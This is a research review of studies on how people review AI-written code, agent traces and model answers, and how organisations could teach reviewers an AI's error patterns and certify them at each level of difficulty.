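Participants looked at labelled passages for longer, especially complex ones. With a label, a 6-line passage that usually took about 15 seconds took 5 seconds longer, and a 25-line passage took 15 seconds (60%) longer. But their eyes jumped about the same distance across the code, which the researchers interpret as equally thorough reading. Jump length is an indirect measure of thoroughness, so the extra time may still have been useful. Some of it was probably spent comparing the code with the prompt, which 14 participants used in their reviews.

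Most participants (20 of 32) said they had judged all the code by the same standards. The other 12 looked for different problems in the labelled passages, and their expectations pointed in opposite directions:

- Those who trusted AI more expected fewer logical errors than from a person but more problems of quality, so they concentrated on readability and consistency with the rest of the code.
- Those who trusted it less expected it to misunderstand the prompt and write code that did the wrong thing, so they concentrated on the logic.

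One test manager in the first group paid little attention to the logic of labelled code unless there was time to spare. A developer in the second group thought that tests usually catch people's logical errors but miss many of the wider range of mistakes that AI makes.

The experiment can't show which expectation was accurate, because no AI had written the code and Khojah and colleagues did not score how many faults people found. Both groups may have been right about the tools they had used. But the first expectation is riskier if it is wrong, because someone who has stopped checking the logic will not find the errors that would reveal the mistake. All six silent defects in *Looks Fine to Me* were logical errors of the kind the test manager would probably have missed, but the researchers chose those defects, so the results don't show how common such errors are.

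### What reviewers say they rely on

For *Plausible Is Not Enough*, Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries about how they review pull requests written by people and by AI. About 65% said they started with less trust in the AI-written ones. These answers are self-reports rather than observations of how the respondents review code.

| What respondents reported | Human-written | AI-written |
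|---|---|---|
| The size of the change affects their trust | 45% | 58% |
| Tests of the risky behaviour are usually what convinces them to approve | 41% | 24% |
| Reasoning through the critical cases is usually what convinces them | 29% | 55% |
| They block a change if they can't resolve a doubt in time | 19% | 44% |

Few respondents seem to rely on a mental model of a particular AI. For human-written code, 78% said the author's track record influenced their trust. For AI-written code, only 32% named the tool's reputation, while 58% named the expertise of the person who prompted it. That person may know little about how the code works. The most common reason respondents gave for finding AI-written changes harder to approve was the AI's lack of knowledge of the wider project, followed by unclear intentions and the absence of anyone accountable for the code.

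*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) asked a similar question about revisions that had already passed automated tests. For every type of change, respondents who were less willing to accept the AI's version without further explanation outnumbered those who were more willing. The gap was smallest for added tests (81 less willing, 39 more willing) and largest for refactors (146 against 21), which reorganise code without changing what it does. More experienced reviewers were no different. The survey somewhat exaggerated the gap, because its question about AI always came second and asked about extra human explanation.

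Reviewers report more caution in these accounts than the experiments found. In the experiment by Singh and colleagues, labelling a revision as AI-written did not clearly change what reviewers accepted. In the eye-tracking study, the label slowed participants but did not change how they scanned the code. The surveys may cover more experienced reviewers and larger changes, but respondents may also be describing how they think they should review rather than how they do.

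### What tests add and what they leave unseen

Tests expose some silent errors, and reviewers can rerun them whenever the code changes. But a pass shows only that the code gave the expected results on the inputs tested. One participant in *Looks Fine to Me* ran the checks, saw them pass and assumed the solution was correct. Another noticed that the supplied example did not cover one of the requirements, tested that requirement and found the defect.

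How likely passing code is to be correct also depends on the difficulty of the work. In a hypothetical example, an agent gets 100 of 1,000 easy changes wrong, and the tests catch 90 of them. Of the 910 changes that pass, 10 are wrong, or about 1%. On harder work, the agent gets 400 of 1,000 changes wrong, and the tests catch only half because there are more situations they might not cover. Of the 800 changes that pass, 200 are wrong, or 25%. A reviewer who learned from the easy changes that passing code is almost always right would trust the harder changes too much.

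If the tests still caught 90% of the errors, about 6% of the passing changes would be wrong. Most of the danger in this example therefore comes from the tests catching a smaller share of errors, which a reviewer can't tell from a passing result. It would help reviewers to know which requirements the tests cover, and Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that tools should show this.

Agents can also run tests themselves and revise their code until it passes. If every change a reviewer receives has passed, passing no longer helps the reviewer tell correct changes from incorrect ones.

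Having the AI write more tests only partly solves the problem, because someone has to judge whether the tests are correct. An agent that treats refunds like cancellations could write a test that expects the wrong total, and its code would pass. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) studied a related problem by having 86 Python programmers judge assertions, which are statements in the code about what should be true when it runs, such as "the total is never negative". Participants judged correct assertions accurately 74% of the time but incorrect ones only 49%, and they were about equally confident in both cases. Plain-language explanations did not help overall.

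### Reviewing the record of an agent's work

Many agents do work that has no tests, such as searching the web and comparing prices. The reviewer gets an answer and a *trace*, a record of the agent's steps that may include screenshots. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies of how people use these traces, each with 12 employees of a large technology company.

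In the first study, participants supervised an agent called Magentic-UI as it carried out tasks in a web browser. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and 10 of 12 completed attempts were wrong. In six of them, the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Three of those six participants noticed, but still got the wrong answer. They also found the trace long and repetitive.

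The second study tried three shorter displays: a flowchart of the agent's steps, a written summary with links to evidence, and a list of the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants recognized wrong answers 39% of the time with the flowchart, 52% with the summary and 65% with the list. Each display came with different tasks, so the differences may not be due to the displays. When participants accepted a wrong answer, they often said that the agent's process looked reasonable.

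For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the list with the full trace and linked each requirement to the evidence for it. New participants judged four answers with the old display and four with the new one. Half the answers were wrong. The counts in the first two rows are calculated from the published percentages and averages.

| | Old display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers that people rejected | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
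| Right answers that people accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Overall accuracy | 73% | 77% |
| Average time when they correctly rejected an answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a right answer (out of 7) | 5.05 | 4.71 |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (out of 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

The new display helped people find errors faster, but they did not find more of them. It also made their confidence less informative. With the old display, people were clearly less sure of the wrong answers they accepted than of the right ones, while with the new one they were about equally sure of both. These averages come from only 11 wrongly accepted answers per display, so the size of the change is very uncertain.

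One possible cause is that the new display repeated the agent's mistakes. The researchers wrote the list by hand but followed the agent's account, so participants saw a green tick beside any requirement the agent wrongly reported meeting. Such a tick hides the error, whereas the highlighted paths in the maze experiments exposed errors.

Participants also tended to check what was easy to check, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed errors elsewhere. The paralegal's habit of comparing figures with the cited page has the same weakness.

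A reasonable process is likely to become a less reliable sign of a correct answer as tasks get longer. Suppose an agent always makes a sensible plan but has a 2% chance of a mistake at each step, and any mistake spoils the answer. It would then get about 10% of five-step tasks wrong and about 64% of fifty-step tasks, even though its plans look equally good for both. Someone who had reviewed only the short tasks would have learned, correctly for those tasks, that a sensible plan usually leads to a right answer.

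## Teaching reviewers an AI's failure patterns

Reviewers don't have to discover every failure pattern by trial and error, as the workers who played Marvin's game did. If an organisation has AI outputs that someone has already graded, it can look for the patterns itself and teach them. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, break this approach into stages. At the paralegal's firm, it would work roughly like this:

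1. The firm runs the assistant on 1,000 leases whose details it already knows, and separates the right forms from the wrong ones.
2. A person or a program looks for groups of similar leases that the assistant often gets wrong.
3. Someone describes each group in words, such as "leases with an amendment that changes the rent".
4. The paralegals learn the descriptions and practise on examples with feedback.
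5. The firm tests whether they can now tell when the assistant is likely to be wrong.

Stringham and colleagues point out that nobody can discover or teach a pattern that is missing from the first step's data. If the firm graded only residential leases, its lessons would not cover overlooked amendments, however well the paralegals learned them.

### Choosing examples to teach

Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, used a few carefully chosen examples to teach people when to rely on an AI. They assumed that people start with some habit of relying on the AI or not, and that each example replaces that habit for similar cases. A *radius* around the example sets how similar a case has to be. The lesson applies to almost nothing if the radius is too small, and it covers cases where it is wrong if the radius is too large.

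Their algorithm adds one example at a time. At each step, it picks the example and radius that would most reduce the losses of a simulated learner. If each lesson holds throughout its region, then

L(chosen) ≤ (1 − 1/e) × L(best) + (1/e) × L(none)

where L is the learner's total loss with the chosen examples, with the best possible set, or with no teaching. This means that the chosen examples achieve at least 63% of the improvement that the best set would. The guarantee applies to real people only if they generalise the way the simulated learner does.

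In the experiment, Mechanical Turk workers answered questions about short passages and could hand any question to a simulated AI. The AI was always right on some topics and always wrong on others, which made its pattern of errors as consistent as possible. Fifty people studied nine examples, each on a different topic. After answering each one, they saw the right answer, the AI's answer and two contrasting examples, then wrote down a rule. Of the 50, 25 wrote accurate rules. Some of the others generalised too far, for example by writing that the AI was good at questions about people when it was good at questions about musicians.

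On 15 test questions, people who had been taught and people who had not both averaged 58 out of 100, although the untaught group had the advantage of seeing the AI's answer before accepting it. Within the taught group, those who had written accurate rules scored 63, compared with 54 for the rest. The teaching may not have caused this gap, because someone who reads carefully enough to write an accurate rule would probably have answered more questions correctly anyway.

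Even people with accurate rules often failed to follow them. The AI scored 53 on the questions they handed to it. It would have scored about 47 if they had chosen questions at random, and close to 100 if they had handed over only the topics it was good at.

The test questions were no harder than the examples, but two of the 11 topics had not appeared in the teaching. When taught participants handed a question to the AI, it scored 43 on the new topics and 51 on the ones they had studied. In the untaught group, the scores were almost equal (57 and 58). This would be expected if the lessons did not carry over to new topics, but there were too few questions on those topics for the difference to be statistically significant.

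### Describing the patterns automatically

Because so many people had struggled to put the patterns into words, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, automated that step. Their method, IntegrAI, starts with data on how people answer alone and when they rely on the AI. It represents each task as an *embedding*, a list of numbers that places similar tasks close together, and searches for regions where people would benefit from changing their habit:

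gain = loss with the current habit − loss when following the region's rule

The rule is either to use the AI's answer or to ignore it. Each region must fall within a set range of sizes, and the same rule must be right for a set share of the region's cases.

A language model then describes the region, based on 15 examples inside it and 5 outside. The program finds the outside example that fits the description best and the inside example that fits it worst. The language model uses both to improve the description. In one illustration, the first description of a group of night-time highway photos did not mention that the roads were nearly empty, but a later one did.

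Mozannar and colleagues tested the lessons on two tasks. In one, people looked for traffic lights in blurred photos. In the other, they answered MMLU questions with help from GPT-3.5.

| | Accuracy on traffic lights | Accuracy on MMLU questions |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |

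The lessons improved accuracy on traffic lights by a statistically significant 5.4 points but made no difference on MMLU. The researchers suggest that GPT-3.5 outperformed the participants by too much for the lessons to help, and that its explanations often already showed when it was unsure.

It is unclear what people learned from the descriptions of the photos. One of the ten descriptions covered "city streets and highways with varying weather conditions, traffic, and signage", which fits almost any photo of a road. Participants given the descriptions had also practised with feedback and seen how accurate the AI was in each region. Another group practised with feedback on examples from a different method, without descriptions, and scored 80.4%. That was not significantly better than the score without lessons, but it was also too close to the 82.6% scored with descriptions to show that the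 descriptions caused the improvement.

The test items in both tasks came from the same datasets as the lessons, and the researchers did not choose them to be harder.

### Which patterns are worth teaching

Stringham and colleagues set out to explain why the lessons had failed on MMLU. One possibility was that GPT-3.5's errors had no patterns worth teaching. To test this, they used two measures:

coverage = errors that fit the pattern ÷ all of the AI's errors

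error ratio = errors that fit the pattern ÷ right answers that fit the pattern

An error ratio of 0.5 means one wrong answer for every two right ones, or an error rate of one in three. The table applies both measures to the paralegal's assistant. The rows for bad scans use the figures from the original worked example, and the other two rows use new, made-up figures.

| Pattern | Wrong forms | Right forms | Coverage | Error ratio |
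|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad scan, residential leases | 40 | 95 | 80% | 0.42 |
| Bad scan, commercial leases | 60 | 70 | 20% | 0.86 |
| Amended clause, commercial leases | 150 | 50 | 50% | 3.00 |
| More than 20 pages, commercial leases | 285 | 615 | 95% | 0.46 |

The amended clause is the most useful pattern to teach for commercial leases. More of the errors are in long leases, but only because most commercial leases are long. A paralegal who relied on length would have to check 900 of the 1,000 forms.

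The error ratio for bad scans doubles on the commercial leases, but their coverage as a cue falls from 80% to 20%. A paralegal who looked only at the forms she opened might miss that drop and conclude that her old cue had become more useful.

Stringham and colleagues counted a pattern as worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5, but they stress that the right threshold depends on the stakes. Theirs would exclude bad scans on residential leases, even though these account for most of the errors on such leases. That threshold suits lessons about when not to use an AI at all, but a reviewer only has to decide whether to check its output. In the worked example, a perfect check was worth making once the chance of an error passed 4%, an error ratio of about 0.04.

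To look for patterns, the researchers grouped questions by the datasets' existing labels, such as the subject of an MMLU question. For GPT-3.5, all five mathematics subjects passed the threshold. So did two health subjects, which together covered 36.7% of its errors on health questions. A lack of patterns therefore does not explain why the lessons failed.

The automatic descriptions are a more likely cause. Stringham and colleagues tested whether four methods could find patterns the researchers already knew about, and had a language model score their descriptions from 1 to 5. A score of 4 meant the description captured the main idea, while descriptions that scored 3 often left out something important. The simplest method, showing GPT-4o all the errors and asking what they had in common, scored between 2.9 and 3.9 on school mathematics and 4.5 on MMLU mathematics. IntegrAI never scored above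 3.25. One of its descriptions for abstract algebra referred to "complex mathematical problem-solving and logical reasoning", which would not help a reviewer recognise an algebra question.

These scores measure whether a method found the known patterns, but not whether it also produced false ones. Giving the methods the AI's written reasoning along with its errors had mixed results. When the descriptions got worse, they tended to mention a problem's complexity or number of steps instead of its subject. A warning that the AI fails on complex problems would be of little help to a reviewer moving to harder tasks, because it would apply to nearly all of them.

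### Fewer patterns in better models

The school mathematics problems came from a set of 4,900, each labelled by the skill it required. GPT-3.5 had five skills that passed the threshold, covering 37.6% of its errors, while the stronger GPT-4o had one, covering 11.2%. Similarly, Claude 3 Opus had four, while the less capable Sonnet and Haiku had seven each. The charts behind these figures leave out one skill with 0% accuracy because it would have distorted the comparison, so the counts may omit the pattern reviewers would most want to know.

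A reviewer could learn GPT-4o's single pattern in a few minutes, but she would have to find almost nine in ten of its errors some other way. If this is typical, lessons will become shorter as models improve but will help reviewers catch a smaller share of errors.

However, part of the drop may come from the fixed threshold. Suppose a model gets 40 problems of one kind wrong and 60 right, for an error ratio of 0.67. If its successor makes half as many errors on every kind of problem, it gets 20 wrong and 80 right, and the ratio falls to 0.25. The pattern no longer meets the threshold, although it accounts for the same share of errors. With better models, trainers may need to lower the threshold and look for tasks where errors are unusually common for that model.

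Clear patterns may also return on harder work, since a model that rarely fails on school mathematics may often fail on something else. The organisation has to grade new outputs to find these patterns, and on hard tasks the graders may miss errors too. If the firm's graders caught only 60% of the errors on amended clauses in the table, they would record 90 wrong forms and 110 right ones, and the error ratio would appear to be 0.8 instead of 3.

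### Predicting errors without improving accuracy

The other possible explanation for the failure on MMLU was that accuracy was the wrong measure. A person may correctly recognise that GPT-3.5 is probably wrong about a question but still be unable to answer it, so the lesson does not improve their accuracy. Stringham and colleagues therefore asked people to predict when the model would fail.

The 20 participants were doctoral students in language processing and their friends. For each of 20 MMLU questions, they said whether they would use GPT-3.5, would not use it or were uncertain. They then learned the patterns from the 2023 experiment by Mozannar and colleagues and answered the same questions again. Eighteen of the 20 improved (p = 0.0009), and the effect size was 0.88 standard deviations, which researchers usually consider large. This is encouraging for reviewers who can pass doubtful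 outputs to a specialist, because they need to predict errors more than correct them.

But the scoring probably inflated the improvement. Five questions matched none of the patterns, and participants got credit on these for recognising that no lesson applied. Their score on them rose from 0% to 63%. Participants couldn't have known before the lessons which patterns would be covered, so this rise doesn't show that they became better at predicting the model's errors. If these questions made up a quarter of the total, they would have added about 16 points to the average score. The whole improvement was 20 points among people without graduate training in computer science and 11 points among those with it. The study also had no comparison group that answered twice without lessons.

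The results for individual subjects are more informative:

| Subject | Correct predictions before lessons | Correct predictions after lessons |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 13% | 87% |
| Elementary mathematics | 60% | 92% |
| High-school statistics | 50% | 31% |
| Machine learning | 50% | 8% |
| Moral scenarios | 64% | 12% |

Participants improved on nearly every subject that the lessons described but got worse on some similar subjects that the lessons didn't cover. One lesson was that GPT-3.5 did well on sociology, and participants seem to have applied it to moral scenarios, where the model often failed. They may also have applied a warning about calculations to statistics and machine learning, and so distrusted correct answers.

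The experiment used the same questions before and after, so it did not test harder ones. But it shows how a correct lesson can do harm just outside the area it covers. If the paralegal learned that the assistant reads rent clauses well, she might trust the rent it reports from a lease with three amendments.

### Warnings during the work

Reviewers don't have to remember a pattern if the software shows it to them when it applies. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested such warnings with 225 people, who spotted fake hotel reviews, classified satellite images or identified birds. Each person judged 30 items. Some worked alone, some saw answers from a simulated AI, and some also saw a warning on the ten items where the AI did badly. The AI was right on 95% of the other items but on only 40% or 20% of those ten, depending on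 the type of item.

People who saw the warnings did better than people without AI on the hotel reviews and the birds, but overall they did not do significantly better than people who saw the AI's answers without warnings. On the satellite images, people were already about 90% accurate alone, and neither the AI nor the warnings made a significant difference.

The warnings helped most clearly with two similar species of woodpecker. People got worse at telling them apart when they saw the AI's answers alone, but not when they also saw the warning. On the hotel reviews, the warnings did not significantly improve accuracy on the items they covered. Cabrera and colleagues suggest that people did not know whether to override the AI. It was right on 20% of reviews with more than three exclamation marks, and there were only two options, so in principle people could have scored 80% on those reviews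 by reversing its answers. Reviewers may therefore need to know what to do about a likely error as well as where to expect one.

The researchers also report that people relied more on the AI when an item had no warning, but they were not significantly more accurate on those items than people who never saw warnings. This reliance was sensible because the AI was right on 95% of those items, but it could be dangerous on harder tasks. If the firm's software warned only about bad scans, the paralegal might assume that a commercial lease without a warning was safe.

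Cabrera and colleagues did not test people separately after training or make later items harder. The warnings also stayed on screen, so the results don't show how much people would have remembered without them.

### Letting trainees see the AI fail

In 2008, Elin Bahner, Anke-Dorothea Hüper and Dietrich Manzey tested training that does not require anyone to find a pattern. They had 24 people supervise a simulated industrial process with an automated aid that diagnosed faults. During training, some participants saw the aid give wrong diagnoses, while others were only told that it could be wrong. Those who had seen wrong diagnoses checked the aid's advice more thoroughly afterward, but still did not check everything they should have. Participants who followed a wrong diagnosis tended to be those who had checked the least. An early failure had a similar effect in the later life-support experiment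 by Manzey and colleagues.

The 2008 experiment does not show whether people who learn to check more in general are better prepared for new kinds of error than people who learn a list. The aid's failures in training and in the test were all wrong diagnoses, so the experiment did not test whether people would also become more alert to a fault that the aid failed to report. It is also not evidence that the extra care would carry over to harder faults, because it compared two kinds of training, not two levels of difficulty.

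### Learning caution from an AI

The self-assessment tutorial by He and colleagues used feedback to teach people how good their own judgement was. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (Hegeman, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people could learn this from watching an AI express uncertainty.

In their experiment, 300 novices looked at pictures of white blood cells and estimated the probability that each was a blast, an immature cell that can be a sign of cancer. They first judged 100 cells and saw the right answer after each one. They then judged another 100 and saw an AI's prediction after each. Finally, they judged new cells with no help or feedback.

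The AI was about 94% accurate, and the researchers showed its predictions to three groups in different forms. The first group saw its original probabilities, which implied it was less accurate than it was. The second saw probabilities adjusted to match its accuracy, mostly below 10% or above 90%. The third saw only the label "blast" or "non-blast".

Only the group that saw the overcautious probabilities became better calibrated. Its calibration error, on a scale where 0 is perfect, fell from 0.063 to 0.041, while the other groups barely changed. To describe what had happened, Hegeman and colleagues fitted this equation to the participants' estimates:

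ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) = α × ln(x ÷ (1 − x)) + β

Here x is the probability a person states, p is how often the cell is a blast when they state that probability, and β allows for a general tendency to guess too high or too low. If α is 1 and β is 0, the person is perfectly calibrated. If α is below 1, their estimates are too extreme. In the group with the cautious AI, α rose from 0.29 to 0.55. Ignoring β, which was small, when people said 90%, the cell was a blast about 65% of the time before they saw the AI and about 77% afterwards.

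The novices started out far too confident, and the cautious AI gave them an example of reasonable certainty, which an AI that was nearly always certain and nearly always right did not. But the novices with the cautious AI seem to have lowered their confidence about all cells without learning which ones were difficult. All three groups became about 3 or 4 percentage points more accurate, and the group with the cautious AI showed no clear extra gain in discrimination.

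People in this experiment learned about their own errors, not the AI's. A similar display might make the paralegal less sure of her own checks, which would be useful on commercial leases if she then sent more of them to a lawyer, but it would not help her choose which ones to send. The final test took place in the same session as the training and had the same mix of easy and difficult cells, so Hegeman and colleagues could not tell whether the caution would last, or whether people would become even less confident when the cells got harder.

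## Training reviewers across levels of difficulty

An organisation could train its reviewers directly on hard cases, rather than hope that lessons from easy ones carry over. It would collect outputs from its AI, have experts establish which ones are wrong, and sort them by difficulty. Reviewers would practise at each level with feedback, then take a separate test for that level. The organisation would let them approve only the kinds of work on which they had passed.

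### Who has proposed what

The closest published plan is the university curriculum in *Educating the Agentic Engineer* (Alenezi, 2026), which takes engineering students through four stages. In the first year they compare AI outputs with known answers, and in the second they look for planted defects. Later they supervise agents on longer tasks, and finally run teams of agents through a whole project. The AI gets more freedom only once students have shown they can check its work. Teachers also plan for students to encounter failures, such as plausible but wrong outputs, and score students' decisions against the right answers because people misjudge their own performance.

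Alenezi describes the benefits as intentions, "not demonstrated effects", and nobody has evaluated the curriculum as a whole. Its stages also differ mainly in how much the AI does alone, and the AI's errors don't necessarily get harder to find as it does more.

Other parts of the scheme come from other papers. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) proposes teaching people to judge AI output against known answers, under time pressure and with feedback. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) recommends regularly measuring how many planted faults reviewers catch, and scheduling practice at doing the work unaided. *I code or AI code* (2026) describes a similar routine for people who score classroom teaching. After a two-day course, the scorers rated five samples, got individual feedback and discussed the scores with their trainer, then repeated this with five more.

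People who read mammograms for the British breast-screening programme regularly test themselves on difficult cases with known outcomes, through a scheme called PERFORMS. Companies that moderate content or label data often mix items with known answers into reviewers' ordinary work. Both practices test people's own judgement of the material, not their ability to find a particular AI's errors.

No published scheme seems to combine levels of difficulty, an AI's own verified errors and a separate pass mark for each level. This report assembles that combination from the parts above, and nobody has tested it.

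### Whether to start with easy cases

In 1952, the psychologist Douglas Lawrence found that rats learned to tell similar levels of brightness apart better if they started with levels that were easier to distinguish. Pashler and Mozer (2012) tested when this works for people (*When does fading enhance perceptual category learning?*).

In the first experiment, students judged whether tones were longer or shorter than half a second. One group heard only tones close to that boundary. The other began with tones of very different lengths, which became more alike as the students improved. On a final test with difficult tones, the groups scored 66% and 68%, so the easy start made no clear difference.

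In another experiment, students sorted cartoon "demons" into two types. Only the height of the horns determined the type, while the eyes, nose and head colour varied at random. Students who had seen only difficult examples scored 49% on the final test, no better than guessing, while those who had started with exaggerated horns scored 69%. The advantage disappeared in a version where the researchers told everyone, halfway through training, that the horns determined the type.

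Easy examples therefore seem to help people discover which feature matters, although *Benefits of fading in perceptual learning* argues that attention to the right feature can't be the whole explanation. If the paralegal's firm already knows that overlooked amendments cause most of the errors, it should tell her. An easy start is more useful when nobody can describe the warning sign. It also helped when the demons differed only in colour saturation, which is hard to put into words. But those students' scores fell from 68% to 57% during the final test, which gave no feedback, and reviewers often work without feedback too.

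The same feature distinguished the demons at both the easy and hard levels, but the assistant's errors have different causes on residential and commercial leases. A course that moved from bad scans to overlooked amendments would teach the wrong feature first. The firm should instead start with an amendment that plainly changes the rent on its first page, then move to one buried in a side letter.

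Easy practice may also produce a more general skill. Ahissar and Hochstein (1997), in *Task difficulty and the specificity of perceptual learning*, found that what people learned on simple visual tasks under easy conditions carried over to new orientations and positions, while what they learned under hard conditions was more specific. Jeter, Dosher and colleagues (2009), in *Task Precision at Transfer Determines Specificity of Perceptual Learning*, disputed that the difficulty of training explains this difference. In their experiments, learning carried over to new tasks that required little precision but not to those that required a lot, however precise the training had been. If review works the same way, easy practice won't prepare reviewers for hard cases, so they will have to practise on those too.

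Other studies also support hard practice. Garcia, Kuai and Kourtzi (2013) found in *Differences in the Time Course of Learning* that training people to tell very similar patterns apart improved their performance more than training them on obviously different ones. *Use of auditory learning to manage listening problems in children* describes a study in which people learned less from practice so easy that they rarely made mistakes. They learned more than one might expect even from the impossible task of telling identical sounds apart. A reviewer who finds nearly every error at one level should probably move up to harder tasks.

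Within each difficulty level, the firm should mix correct and incorrect forms that look alike. *Effects of interleaved and blocked study* (Carvalho and Goldstone, 2014) explains that alternating between categories draws attention to the differences between them, while studying one category at a time draws attention to what its members share. A reviewer mostly needs to notice the differences, though a short run of examples of one failure pattern may still help when she first meets it.

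Nearly all of this research is about seeing and hearing. It is reasonable evidence about how people learn to notice signs of a problem, such as an unusual shadow on a scan or a clause that refers to a missing document. It is much weaker evidence about how they learn to judge whether a long argument holds, where a reviewer may look at the faulty step and still accept it. Gains from practice also often disappear when the task changes, as *Transfer in Rule-Based Category Learning Depends on the Training Task* reports.

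### Sorting cases into levels

The simplest way to grade cases by difficulty is to ask experts how difficult each one looks. Timing people as they do the task is also easy. But both methods measure how hard the task is to do, and reviewers can struggle to spot errors even in simple tasks.

Item response theory, which Kelly and colleagues adapted to study beliefs about AI, estimates difficulty from test results instead. Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, applied it to six sets of test questions, using the published results of more than 4,000 language models on each. In their version, a model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has a 50% chance of answering it correctly. Newer models outside the sample also did worse on the questions rated as harder. But the difficulty estimates had little or no correlation with most human measures,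 such as school grade and expert ratings. They could help the firm predict where an AI will err, but not which errors its staff will miss.

Asking a model how hard people will find something doesn't work well either. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared difficulty estimates from more than 20 models with the results of real exam candidates. The average rank correlation was 0.28, where 1 means the model put the questions in the right order and 0 means its order was unrelated to the right one. On medical licensing questions, the average was only 0.13. GPT-4.1 did best with 0.44, while the newer GPT-5 scored 0.34. GPT-5 improved to 0.47 when they averaged its estimates across prompts that asked it to imitate students of different abilities. All of these models are now old, but the results give little reason to assume that a model which is better at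 solving problems is better at judging what people find hard.

The most relevant measure of difficulty for reviewer training is how often people catch the error. Pashler and Mozer suggest ranking natural examples by how accurately a panel of people classifies them. The firm could give each wrong form to ten experienced paralegals for a fixed time and record how many find the mistake. With so few people, an error that half of all paralegals would catch will usually score between 30% and 70%. That is precise enough to sort errors into about three levels, but not ten.

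### A source of verified errors

*FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) presents five datasets of questions with long answers, and experts' notes on what is wrong with the flawed answers. The questions cover medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and Lojban.

The medical set is the best model for training reviewers because an AI made its errors without being asked to. It contains 319 exam questions, and a version of GPT-4 got 80% of them wrong. Two clinicians answered each question and assessed the AI's reasoning without seeing the official answer. They took a median of 29 minutes per question. At that pace, the 480 practice trials that Pashler and Mozer's students finished within an hour would take 232 hours.

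In some of the other sets, the researchers had a model insert errors into correct solutions. For the graduate-level science questions, experts then rewrote many of the flawed solutions to make them more convincing. The resulting practice material is difficult, but its errors may not match those an AI makes in ordinary work.

The dataset can also be used to test whether reviewers can identify the error in an answer, which is stricter than asking whether the answer is wrong. On the medical questions with reliable answers, a single clinician recognised 44% of the flawed answers as flawed. In a comparison of 125 flawed answers, the clinician identified the error described in the reference notes 34% of the time. A reviewer who rejects a flawed answer for the wrong reason is right by luck and may miss the next one. A certification test should therefore ask reviewers to point to the error.

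### A scorecard for each level

Suppose the firm tests the paralegal on 100 forms that contain errors mixed with 100 correct ones, and counts an error as found only if she can point to it. The results below are invented.

| Level | Errors found | Catch rate | Right forms rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: the figure differs from the cited page | 58 of 60 | 97% | 2 of 60 |
| 2: one labelled amendment changes the figure | 25 of 30 | 83% | 3 of 30 |
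| 3: several documents together change the figure | 3 of 10 | 30% | 3 of 10 |
| All levels | 86 of 100 | 86% | 8 of 100 |

With a single pass mark of 80%, the firm would certify her for everything. Suppose the next 1,000 commercial leases contain 300 errors (30 at level 1, 90 at level 2 and 180 at level 3). If she checked every form, the firm would expect her to miss 42 errors based on her average, but it should expect 142 based on her rate at each level.

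Ten errors are also too few to judge her on level 3. Catching 3 out of 10 is consistent with a true catch rate of about 11% to 60%. Catching 12 out of 40 narrows the range to 18–45%, which is enough to fail her with some confidence.

The last column is necessary because anyone can catch every error by rejecting every form. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts who checked an AI's ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of the planted errors and objected to 10% of the correct outputs. There is no agreed standard for what a reviewer should achieve. For intelligence gathering from public sources, *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) lists as an open question the minimum an overseer needs to know about language models.

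Even a good scorecard will somewhat overstate how many errors reviewers would catch on the job, because half of the forms in this test are wrong and people miss more errors when errors are rare. The paralegal also has to check every form, so the test doesn't measure whether she would have chosen the right ones to check. A second part could give her 200 forms and enough time to check 50. Reviewers may need to practise choosing forms as much as checking them. In the workshops described in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), most participants who had to oversee an AI grader began by regrading all the students' tests themselves. Some proposed focusing on cases where they expected the AI to do worse, such as tests with zero or full marks.

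### Missing answers, new models and cost

At the hardest level, the firm may not know the right answers. In the medical part of *FindTheFlaws*, neither clinician chose the official answer on 97 of the 319 questions, and the researchers marked these as unreliable. The clinicians or the official answers may have been wrong, or medical practice may differ between Britain and the United States. If the firm trains reviewers with a faulty answer key, it will teach them to reject correct work.

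Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue in *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* that some tasks, such as deciding what a set of experiments implies about whether a future AI will be safe, have no clear criteria for success and that human judgement of them is systematically flawed. They expect that training the judges and giving them better tools will not be enough for such tasks. For research, they suggest stand-ins with known answers, such as questions that experts can judge but other people can't, or scientific problems solved after the AI's training data ends. A firm could also train reviewers on these stand-ins, but it would still be relying on what they learned carrying over to tasks without known answers.

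A model update can also move the error boundary and make part of the training set obsolete. The AI errors in *FindTheFlaws* come from versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so a reviewer who practised on them might learn to look for mistakes that current models rarely make. The verified answers are still usable, so the firm can run each new model on the same leases, collect its new errors and test its reviewers again, at least at the top level.

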